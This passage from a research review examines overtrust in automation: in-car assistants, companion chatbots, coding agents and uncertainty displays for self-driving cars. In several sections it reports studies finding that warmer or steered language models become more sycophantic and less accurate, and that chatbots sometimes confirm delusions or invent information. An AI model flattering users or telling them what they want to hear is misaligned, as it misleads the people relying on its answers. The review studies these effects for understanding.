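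The Australian interviews are a little more systematic. One person said that with Zoe it felt as if "someone else is here to help me". Another compared it to bringing a passenger along, and several tried to keep talking after their two minutes with Zoe were up. Others disliked the idea, and one found it "weird" to engage with a language model. Cockram and colleagues sort drivers into those who want an assistant for safety, for entertainment or for company. The interviews show that some people want company in a car, but two minutes with Zoe is too little to show that a bond had formed. One driver who was wary of the automation still told the safety driver, right after talking to Zoe, "I won't trust the system."

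*Beyond Voice Assistants* studied a social robot in cars that people drove themselves. Its researchers believe companionship will matter more at Level 5, where people may be alone and bored. Companionship would also be least risky there, since nobody has to supervise the car. The assistants on sale today are arriving in Level 2 cars, where a bored driver must still supervise the car. None of these studies measured whether a feeling of companionship makes drivers supervise less well.

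### An assistant that says what it does not know

Hardin's simplest proposal is that an assistant with no access to the driving system should say so. If asked why the car braked, it could answer that it detected the braking but can't tell what caused it. Hardin doubts that separate voices would be enough, and he wants researchers to test different ways of explaining this limit, such as a plain statement or a simple diagram. He also asks whether people would stop finding the assistant helpful once they knew about it. That might be acceptable for supervision, since a driver who thinks less of the assistant can still drive safely.

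Feng notes that "I will yield", "please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" each give the driver a different idea of who is responsible for what. A language model can word the same message differently each time, so it could turn a caution into something that sounds like permission. Trained drivers still crashed on the Volvo track, so even a correct statement may not be enough.

Hardin's proposed experiment would test how drivers react to learning whether their assistant is connected to the driving system. Each assistant would have no connection, a partial one or a full one. Some drivers would learn during the drive which kind they had, and the researchers would measure trust and perceived risk before and after. A hidden researcher could simulate the assistants, as long as they seemed to work.

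To find out whether trust in a car's conversation carries over to its driving, researchers would have to vary the quality of each separately, as Feng suggests. Four groups of drivers would each get an assistant that gives either good or poor advice, in a car that drives either well or badly. If trust carries over, drivers with the good adviser should watch the road less and step in later than drivers with the poor adviser when the car's driving is the same. Taylor and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they varied the robot's accuracy without changing the driving, but they did not measure how closely people watched the road.

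Such a study would need far more people than the driving experiments so far. If good advice affected monitoring about as much as humanlike sound affects trust in the pooled studies (0.30 standard deviations), researchers would need about 350 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Taylor and colleagues had 30, and Cockram and colleagues had 40. The drivers would also have to come back over several weeks, because a single session gives them little time to grow fond of the assistant or learn that it isn't driving the car.

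## Chat assistants that people feel close to

Drivers in the experiments with in-car assistants spent minutes or hours with them, while some people talk to a chatbot every day for months and call it a friend or a partner. These chatbot users offer the most direct evidence on whether people yield more to a machine they feel they have a relationship with, although they usually yield a judgement or a decision rather than control of a vehicle.

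*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who asked their AI companions to interpret other people's behaviour and advise on what to do next in a romance. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions often expressed needs, and one companion kept asking its user to reassure it of her love. These accounts show that some people defer to a chatbot they feel close to, but not how common this is or whether the closeness causes it.

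### How often people let Claude decide

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for deference in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team studied "disempowerment", which they define as coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really one's own, or act against one's values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment instead.

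A small AI model first filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of disempowerment potential and on four "amplifying factors" that the researchers thought might make disempowerment more likely. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

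| What the model rated | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
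| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the AI | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to it completely | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Dependency | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

The second and third rows describe the behavior closest to yielding control. Users rarely surrendered control completely, but in nearly 1% of conversations they regularly left some significant decisions to Claude. These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a severe case rated as moderate still counts as agreement by that standard.

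Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk. About 8% had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. People usually asked for the verdicts and scripts Claude gave them, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then told Claude that the message hadn't sounded like them and that they should have followed their own intuition.

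Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring is not harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. It is overtrust only if Claude's judgement is worse than the user assumes. That is a real risk when someone asks Claude whether a partner is manipulative, because Claude has heard only one side. But a rating of potential doesn't show whether Claude's answer was wrong.

### Why attachment and deference go together

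Conversations with stronger signs of attachment had more disempowerment potential, as did those where the user treated Claude as an authority. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these two factors were also the most strongly associated with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. So in ordinary use, people who show signs of attachment to a chatbot seem to yield more to it.

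This is a correlation, and attachment need not be the cause. Someone whose marriage is collapsing may grow attached to Claude and also ask it what to do. Another person may hand over decisions first and become attached because the advice seems to work. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see which came first. The same model also rated everything from the same transcript, using overlapping definitions. For example, a user who tells Claude "you know better than me" is treating it as an authority and has also come close to handing over a judgement.

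The topic of conversation could by itself produce a strong correlation between attachment and deference. Suppose that a tenth of conversations are personal and the rest are about work. Suppose also that attachment appears in 5% of personal conversations and 0.05% of work ones, that deference appears in 8% and 0.5% respectively, and that attachment has no effect on deference within either topic. Across all conversations, deference would still appear in about 7.4% of those with attachment and 1.2% of those without. This sixfold difference would arise only because both are more common in personal conversations.

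Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether they have handed over too much control. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for this. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, which they presumably still held.

### A month with a friendlier or colder model

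To find out whether a relationship changes what people do, researchers have to influence the relationship themselves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with an open language model, Llama-3.1-70B. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a list *v*, called a steering vector, that makes the model's replies friendlier when they add it to the model's own list *h*:

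*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

With λ at 1, the model joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might. With λ at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Adjusting λ gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't undo it by asking the model to behave differently.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each a model with one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly chose whether each person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares everyone who had a friendlier model (λ above 0) with everyone who had a colder one (λ below 0).

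| Rating on a scale from 0 to 100 | Friendlier minus colder |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) |

Friendliness made people feel much closer to the AI, but it raised reliance by less than three points out of 100, which was barely significant (*p* = .042). Even that may overstate how much more they yielded to it, because only one of the two statements in the reliance score describes leaving something to the machine. That statement is about having used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. The other is about wishing to talk to it about problems between sessions.

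Kirk and colleagues did not measure trust directly. The helpfulness ratings are the nearest substitute, and they suggest that people relied slightly more on the friendlier model without thinking it more useful. The researchers also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and possible charity donations with the model to see whether it could sway them. They will report those results in a separate paper, and they should be better evidence of yielding than a questionnaire.

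The topic of conversation mattered more for reliance than the model's manner. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This may be partly because conversations about sleep or a career produce advice people can act on, while debates about policy usually don't.

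Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the relationship, because the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with users whether or not they were right. In tests without participants, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. So people may have followed the friendlier model's advice a little more often because it recommended what they already wanted to do.

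Friendlier models started out 11 points more engaging than colder ones, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same period, people grew sadder each week about the conversations ending, especially with the friendlier models, so people can tire of a chatty machine and still miss it more. Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5, and the most effusive model put people off.

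### Needing a chatbot and following its advice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

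People who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the trial were more emotionally dependent on it, meaning they felt a greater need for it and more distress without it. The researchers measured trust and final dependence at about the same time and did not vary trust, so either could have led to the other. Average dependence was low at the start, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

For the same amount of daily use, people who used the chatbot's more humanlike, expressive voice were less dependent on it than people who typed. But they used the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and longer use was associated with more dependence. If a voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, a comparison at equal usage would miss that effect.

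Personal conversations were associated with slightly less dependence than freely chosen ones, but with more reliance in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Both results can be right, because needing a chatbot is different from acting on its advice. People who used the neutral voice asked for more advice, while those who used the expressive voice made more small talk. A friendlier character may therefore lead people to chat with it more but ask it for less advice.

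Sycophantic assistants can also affect whom people turn to for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal topics over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, and becoming more certain did not explain it.

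That suggests a relationship can draw people towards a machine's advice without convincing them that the advice is better. But the analysis has the same weakness as the one for Iris, because the researchers varied the AI's behaviour, not the feeling of being understood. They also attribute 48% of the difference to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to being in a good mood. The three shares add up to 141%, so the explanations must overlap.

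### Warm models that make more mistakes

Overtrust can grow even if trust stays the same, because the machine can get worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the answers in conversations to be warmer without changing their content, then retrained five language models on them. They asked the original and warmer models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

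The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four question sets range from 4.9 to 8.6, so the larger figures probably refer to particular models or conditions.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. Yet most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

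The researchers also retrained three of the models on cold, concise answers, and those versions did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining itself doesn't seem to be the cause. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and the researchers had expected models that learn from human writing to do the same.

If a model answers 15 of 100 questions wrongly and a user believes 80% of the wrong answers, she ends up with 12 false beliefs. If a warm version gets 7.4 more wrong and she still believes 80% of its wrong answers, she ends up with about 18.

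Warmth might make people believe more of a chatbot's wrong answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this by giving 199 people a warm or a neutral chatbot to help with six difficult trivia questions. Both chatbots answered half of the questions wrongly, and people could check anything online. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. But warmth did not noticeably change whether they checked the answers. That depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots, and some people checked everything while others checked nothing. Participants were paid for each question whether or not they got it right, so they had little reason to be careful.

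*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, reports an experiment in which neither a warm style nor references to the user's background detectably changed how much people relied on the assistant. People's knowledge of AI and their agreeableness were better predictors of reliance. A warm tone may therefore have little or no effect on reliance, and the extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found seem to be the more serious problem.

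### Thinking that a machine means well

These results make more sense if people can think a machine means well without thinking it is competent. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, asked 270 US Reddit users about three kinds of trust in an assistant that appeared beside a post: trust in its ability, its integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles) and its benevolence (whether it cares about the user's interests). The assistant displayed either one function or three, with or without a short explanation of its output.

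Neither change reliably made the assistant seem more intelligent or trustworthy. But people who saw it as more like a person rated it as more benevolent. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, seeing it as more like a person was not reliably linked to trust in its ability or integrity.

Mao and colleagues did not vary how humanlike the assistant was, so this too is a correlation, from one brief encounter. Still, it fits the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, where a friendlier model made people feel understood but did not seem more helpful. It also fits the finding that a ChatGPT-based car assistant raised emotional trust more than trust in its competence. Iris did raise trust in the car's competence, though perhaps partly because it seemed well informed.

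Trust in a machine's goodwill could still cause problems if it lasts after the machine fails, as Lee and See expect. Mao and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a machine becomes less reliable, people's trust in it falls less if it is humanlike. If so, feeling close to a machine would do more to make people excuse its mistakes than to make them trust it in the first place.

### Letting a coding agent get on with it

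People also hand over more and more work to software they have no obvious bond with. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic studied its use in early 2026, the default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could let it proceed without asking. According to Blockchain News, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, according to jc-aiwiki, though a typical stretch lasted 45 seconds.

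That looks like the complacency of Ullrich and colleagues' participants, who checked on the cat less each week. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. They may still be supervising the agent, but by watching for the steps that matter instead of approving every one.

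More interruptions by experienced users don't prove that they supervise well. Someone who no longer approves each step can't refuse a bad one and has to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong, and people who distrusted the agent may have quit long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's own text, which describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their preferences.

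Approving every step is also weaker supervision than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests, and suggests that approval can become a habit. The figure alone doesn't show a habit, because approving 97% would be right if the other 3% were bad. At that approval rate, a user who saw 30 requests in a session would still have a 60% chance of refusing at least one (1 − 0.97^30). But people tend to miss rare problems, as the viewers of road clips did.

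Researchers can't tell whether users overtrust the agent without knowing how many harmful actions it attempts and how many of those the users stop. Anthropic reports that automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product, but if the result holds, a user who stops approving each step is no less safe. Overtrust also depends on what the agent can damage. A user can usually undo a bad edit to a file under version control, but may not be able to recover a deleted customer database.

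Programmers hand over a great deal of control to their agents, apparently because the agents have worked for them before. The study of Claude conversations would have captured little of this because its first step removed purely technical exchanges, so its low rates for software development don't show that programmers hand over little.

### From advice to driving

Feeling close to an assistant seems most likely to affect the decisions a driver makes before she needs to react. Suppose a tired woman tells her car's assistant that she's had an awful day and thinks the car can manage the motorway while she rests her eyes. The warm models made the most extra mistakes when users expressed both sadness and a wrong belief, as she has. An assistant built on such a model might agree with her. She could then use partial automation in a way its makers never intended, even though her opinion of how well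 the car steers hasn't changed.

Researchers could look for such effects without waiting years for a bond to form. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people's sense of the AI as a friend or a tool had settled by the end of the first week. But the effect on reliance was small. The experiment had about 400 people at each setting, and a driving study with 40 people would almost certainly miss an effect of that size.

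The evidence on chatbots applies much less to the moment when a car needs its driver. Claude's advice has no effect until the user acts on it, and someone who gets a draft message from Claude can sleep on it, ask a friend or never send it. A car that is steering itself stays in control unless the driver steps in, and the drivers on the Volvo track had only seconds to do so. A coding agent that works without approval also keeps going unless someone intervenes, though a programmer can often reverse its mistakes afterwards.

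## Displays and briefings that tell drivers what the car cannot do

The drivers on the Volvo track had only seconds to act, partly because the car gave no warning that it would not avoid the obstacle. A display showing the software's confidence level might have given them more time. A briefing can inform drivers before the trip, though the Volvo drivers' training shows that this doesn't always work. Both methods are meant to match drivers' trust to what the car can do, regardless of why they trust it too much.

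### Seven bars in the snow

*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested such a display with 59 Swedish drivers. In a simulator, the car drove itself through snow that could exceed its abilities. One group had a row of seven bars on the instrument panel, like the signal bars on a phone, which filled up as the car's estimate of its own driving ability rose. The other group had no such display.

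Drivers with the bars took control faster on average when they needed to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also reported trusting the car less, which the researchers counted as a success because the car was unreliable in snow and high trust was probably too high. The same drop in trust would have been a bad result on a clear, dry road.

These drivers reported less trust but, by looking away more, relied on the car more. They may have been counting on the bars to know when to look up, which is efficient as long as the bars fall before the car fails. Suppose drivers without bars catch 70% of failures, while drivers with bars catch 95% of the failures the bars signal but only 40% of the others, because they are looking elsewhere. The bars then help only if they signal more than about 55% of failures. In a car that the driver must supervise at all times, looking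 away more would itself be a fault.

### A confused face and a racing heart

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a simpler signal, a confused-looking face with open palms that appeared on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers with this symbol had a longer time to collision, meaning more seconds before they would have hit something. But they gave the car higher trust ratings, whereas Helldin's drivers had given lower ones.

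Both teams presented their results as good news, and both may be right. A car that displays its uncertainty is more dependable overall than one that doesn't, even if the display makes people doubt its ability in snow. The face may also have made the car more likable. Without a separate measure of how much trust the car deserved, we can't tell from a rise or fall in the ratings whether calibration improved.

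In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested whether drivers' trust changed with conditions during a drive. They put 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car on a foggy motorway and gave them visual search puzzles on a tablet. Half had a display with an animated heartbeat, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. At the end of the 20-minute drive, in the thickest fog, the car signalled everyone to take over, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

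| Average result | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Time until the driver steered or used a pedal | 2.1 s | 2.4 s (not significant) |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Correct answers about the traffic, during an earlier pause | 68% | 49% |
| Effort, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The drivers with the heartbeat reacted about as fast as the others but avoided the vehicle with more time to spare, probably because they already knew what was around them. Their trust also rose as the fog thinned, by about 16 points out of 100 for each of the three steps from the thickest fog to clear air. The other drivers' trust rose by less than one point per step, although they could see the same fog through the windscreen.

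Lee and See call this quality resolution, the degree to which trust changes with the system's capability. Resolution is better evidence of calibration than a low average level of trust. A driver who always rates their trust in the car at 60 out of 100 has the same average as one who rates it at 90 in clear air and 30 in fog.

Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat because it is humanlike, and thought a calm one might raise trust in the car, but it did not do so significantly. They suggest that such effects need an obvious human feature, such as a face. That would fit Beller's result, but neither experiment compared its humanlike signal with a plain one.

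Monitoring the display also took effort. Before the takeover, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it, and they solved fewer puzzles than the other group even when the heartbeat was at its slowest. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking in a car that drives safely, and they cite research by Large and others (2017) in which drivers who monitored such a display for a long time missed changes in it. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, concludes that showing operators how a system is performing can improve calibration but may add to their workload and slow their decisions.

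Designers have looked for signals that are easier to notice. In a test described by Kunze (2018) in *Augmented reality displays for communicating uncertainty information in automated driving*, 46 people sorted visual signals by urgency, and changes in hue gave the clearest order. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three ways to draw drivers' gaze back to the road while they do something else on a head-up display, which projects images into their forward view.

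A single signal for the whole car can still mislead. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback*, argue for separate feedback on each function. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford was steering well at 75 mph, but its cruise control could not respond to a stopped car. A bar showing the car's overall confidence might still have been nearly full.

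### What a briefing can do

A briefing before the drive doesn't distract the driver on the road. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 people an introduction designed either to raise or to lower their trust in a simulated Level 3 car. During the 17-minute drive, they had to take over once to avoid a collision. People given the trust-raising introduction looked at the road less and took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the others. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 38 metres in that time. Six people in the trust-raising group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did.

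If the introductions had made no difference and the groups were the same size, all six collisions would fall in one group only about one time in 50. The experiment shows that an introduction alone can change what drivers do, but without a neutral introduction for comparison, it can't show whether the favourable one made people careless or the cautious one made them careful.

Telling drivers about the car's limits may not be enough to prevent crashes. Sixteen of the 60 Volvo drivers who were trained on those limits still crashed after the car had driven almost perfectly for half an hour. A briefing may affect drivers less as they gain good experience with the car, much as the clip of the failing robot stopped affecting the cat owners within a week.

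Kraus and colleagues (2019) followed this build-up in two simulator experiments with 31 and 47 people. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre by a self-driving car. In the first experiment, trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 among those whose car never malfunctioned. A request to take over briefly lowered trust, as did a malfunction in which the car gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

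In the second experiment, the researchers told some people beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. These people also experienced a malfunction during practice. The table shows average trust among people whose car later malfunctioned.

| | Just before | Just after | One manoeuvre later | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
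| First experiment, no explanation | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Second experiment, no explanation | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Second experiment, explained beforehand | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Knowing about the weakness did not noticeably lower people's trust before the drive, and it seems to have prevented the drop after the malfunction. Carmakers might therefore be able to be frank about a car's limits without putting people off. But each of these two groups had only 11 or 12 people, so the difference between them is uncertain.

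It is less clear whether the briefing reduced overtrust. A driver whose trust drops after a malfunction may watch the car more closely for a while, and a briefing that prepares her for the malfunction could prevent that extra caution. Kraus and colleagues measured trust with questionnaires, so they can't show whether this happened. The quick recovery in trust may also have been reasonable, because the car had handled the malfunction itself and nobody was hurt. If the driver had needed to catch the failure herself, one smooth manoeuvre afterwards would not have been a good reason to relax.

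### Fitting the warning to the driver

A standard briefing or display gives a nervous driver and an overconfident one the same message. Adaptive calibration tries to give each driver the message she needs. The car estimates how much the driver trusts it from her behavior, such as how often she looks at the road, and compares that estimate with its current ability. If she trusts it far too much, it can make the display more prominent or prompt her to watch the road or take over earlier. If she trusts it too little, it can show her more of what it has detected.

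Some evidence supports the first step. In the heartbeat experiment, trust was about 29 points lower on a 100-point scale for each extra glance per second at the road or the instruments. But a driver may look up often because she enjoys the view rather than because she distrusts the car.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, estimate more than trust. Their model also tracks how risky the driver thinks the situation is and how heavy her mental workload is. Each of the three changes from one second to the next by the same kind of rule. For trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

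*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

Here *T*(*k*) is trust at second *k*, and *d*(*k*) is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. *a* measures how slowly her trust changes, *b* how much roadworks affect it, and *c* a steady drift. The model predicts that she will use the automation if her trust is above her personal threshold for trust, her sense of risk is below her threshold for risk, or her workload is above her threshold for workload. Each driver therefore requires 12 estimates, three for each of the three states plus the three thresholds.

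To see how the model could work in a car, suppose that *a* is 0.98, *b* is −0.01 and *c* is 0.016. On an open road, the driver's trust settles at 0.8. When she enters roadworks, her trust starts falling towards 0.3, and after *k* seconds it is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.98^*k*. Suppose also that the car rates its own ability at 0.9 on the open road and 0.4 in roadworks, and prompts her whenever her trust exceeds that rating by more than 0.2.

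The car does not prompt her on the open road. At the start of the roadworks, the gap between her trust and the car's ability is 0.4, so the car prompts her at once. Without a prompt, her trust would take 26 seconds to come within 0.2 of the car's ability, and at 40 km/h she would drive about 290 metres in that time. If her threshold for using the automation is 0.5, and risk and workload play no part, she would leave it on for 46 seconds, or about 510 metres, which is longer than many roadworks.

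Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people who drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city with construction zones and rated their trust, risk and workload at junctions. The model closely matched all three ratings for nine people. For 13, its predictions of whether the automation was on were correct at least 80% of the time. However, for three of those 13 it predicted no switching at all, which can be accurate for someone who rarely switches.

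Predicting behaviour that had not been used to fit the model was harder. For seven people the model had fitted well, the researchers estimated its parameters from the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. The model was right more than 80% of the time for four people, but for two it did worse than a coin toss, at 41% and 36%.

The automation in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment does not show that the model can detect overtrust. The model also represents reliance only as having the automation on or off, so it does not distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is asleep. That is the most important difference for a car that needs supervision.

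### When the car is wrong about itself

Even a perfect estimate of the driver's trust is useless if the car's estimate of its own ability is wrong. The software in the Volvo did not detect the garbage bag, so it would have rated its ability as high until impact. Adaptive calibration would then have encouraged a wary driver to relax. The fog in Kunze and colleagues' simulator was a much easier case, because the one failure came in the thickest fog, after the heartbeat had been fast for 40 seconds.

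Some limits are easier to signal because they depend on things the car can measure, such as its speed. At highway speeds, a Ford with BlueCruise could have shown its driver a message that the cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles. But the message would have been on for most of a highway journey, and she would probably have stopped noticing it.

A warning that is usually unnecessary has the same problem. If a car needs help in one work zone out of ten but warns the driver at every one, nine out of ten warnings will be unnecessary. Researchers call the result the cry-wolf effect. Drivers can also learn to do the minimum that a warning requires, as Autopilot users did with its reminders. Warning only when failure is likely would keep warnings credible but miss more failures, and a driver who had learned to count on the warnings might not be looking when the car failed without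 one.

### Telling people where an AI is weak

Recent experiments outside driving have tested what happens when a machine's statement about its own weakness is sometimes wrong. For *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues asked 272 people to judge from a short profile whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most got advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and others saw how accurate it had been on similar profiles.

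People without any advice got 78.0% right. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 79.0%, and those who also knew its overall accuracy got 79.6%. People got 82.5% right when they saw the confidence score and 81.5% when they saw the AI's accuracy for similar people. Following the AI every time would have given 80%, so either of these made people slightly more accurate than the AI alone.

The researchers also made the indicator misleading in half of the cases where the AI was wrong. When the indicator correctly suggested doubt, people followed the AI's mistakes less often than those who saw only its answers. When it wrongly suggested confidence, they followed the mistakes more often, because they had learned to trust the indicator, as Helldin's drivers may have learned to trust the bars. Making a better indicator is also difficult. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to find the AI's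 weak spots, using equal numbers of the AI's right and wrong answers, and this model was accurate only 66% of the time.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested briefings instead. They gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. The frankest introduction showed that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Each person then judged 15 of the AI's predictions.

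The introductions had small and inconsistent effects. On average, they explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's measured performance. Whether the examples showed the AI doing well or badly made no detectable difference. People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but they had little chance to learn because only the researchers knew which predictions were right. Drivers get clearer feedback, at least when the car makes a mistake they can see.

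The set of 15 cases people saw explained much more of the variation, about 31%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but some of the effect must be arithmetic. If everyone rated their trust in the AI at 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, those who saw it perform at 70% would count as perfectly calibrated and those who saw it perform at 50% would be 20 points off. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

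### What counts as well calibrated

Another difficulty with Ventura and colleagues' measure is choosing which performance figure to compare trust with. They tried six, including accuracy (the share of all predictions that were right) and recall (the share of melanomas the AI caught). The same person can look well calibrated by one figure and overtrusting by another. A driver faces the same ambiguity, because a car that handles 99.9% of kilometres without help may still miss half the stopped vehicles in its lane.

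A trust rating of 70 also may not mean that someone expects the machine to be right 70% of the time. Ventura and colleagues' participants seem to have treated the two as much the same, since their trust in a prediction and their estimate of its accuracy had a correlation of 0.87. But if people barely distinguish the two questions, their answers may only reflect a general impression. Behzad and colleagues avoided translating a rating into a probability by comparing what people did when the machine was right with what they did when it was wrong.

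*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) objects to calibrating trust when the decision is open-ended. It argues that calibration requires a known right answer, an unchanging standard and a fixed set of options. Its example is a hiker at a fork in the path with a storm coming. An AI correctly tells her which path is shorter, and she takes it, finds no shelter, slips and injures her head. She trusted the AI exactly as much as its answer deserved, but her real problem was whether to go on at all. She could have waited, turned back or asked an experienced hiker.

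Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and much of driving is well defined. A driver who expects the car to brake for a stopped vehicle when it won't is wrong. Their objection applies better to the tired woman who asks her car's assistant whether she can rest her eyes on the motorway. She could have an accurate idea of how often the car needs help and still make a bad decision, because she should be considering whether to stop for the night.
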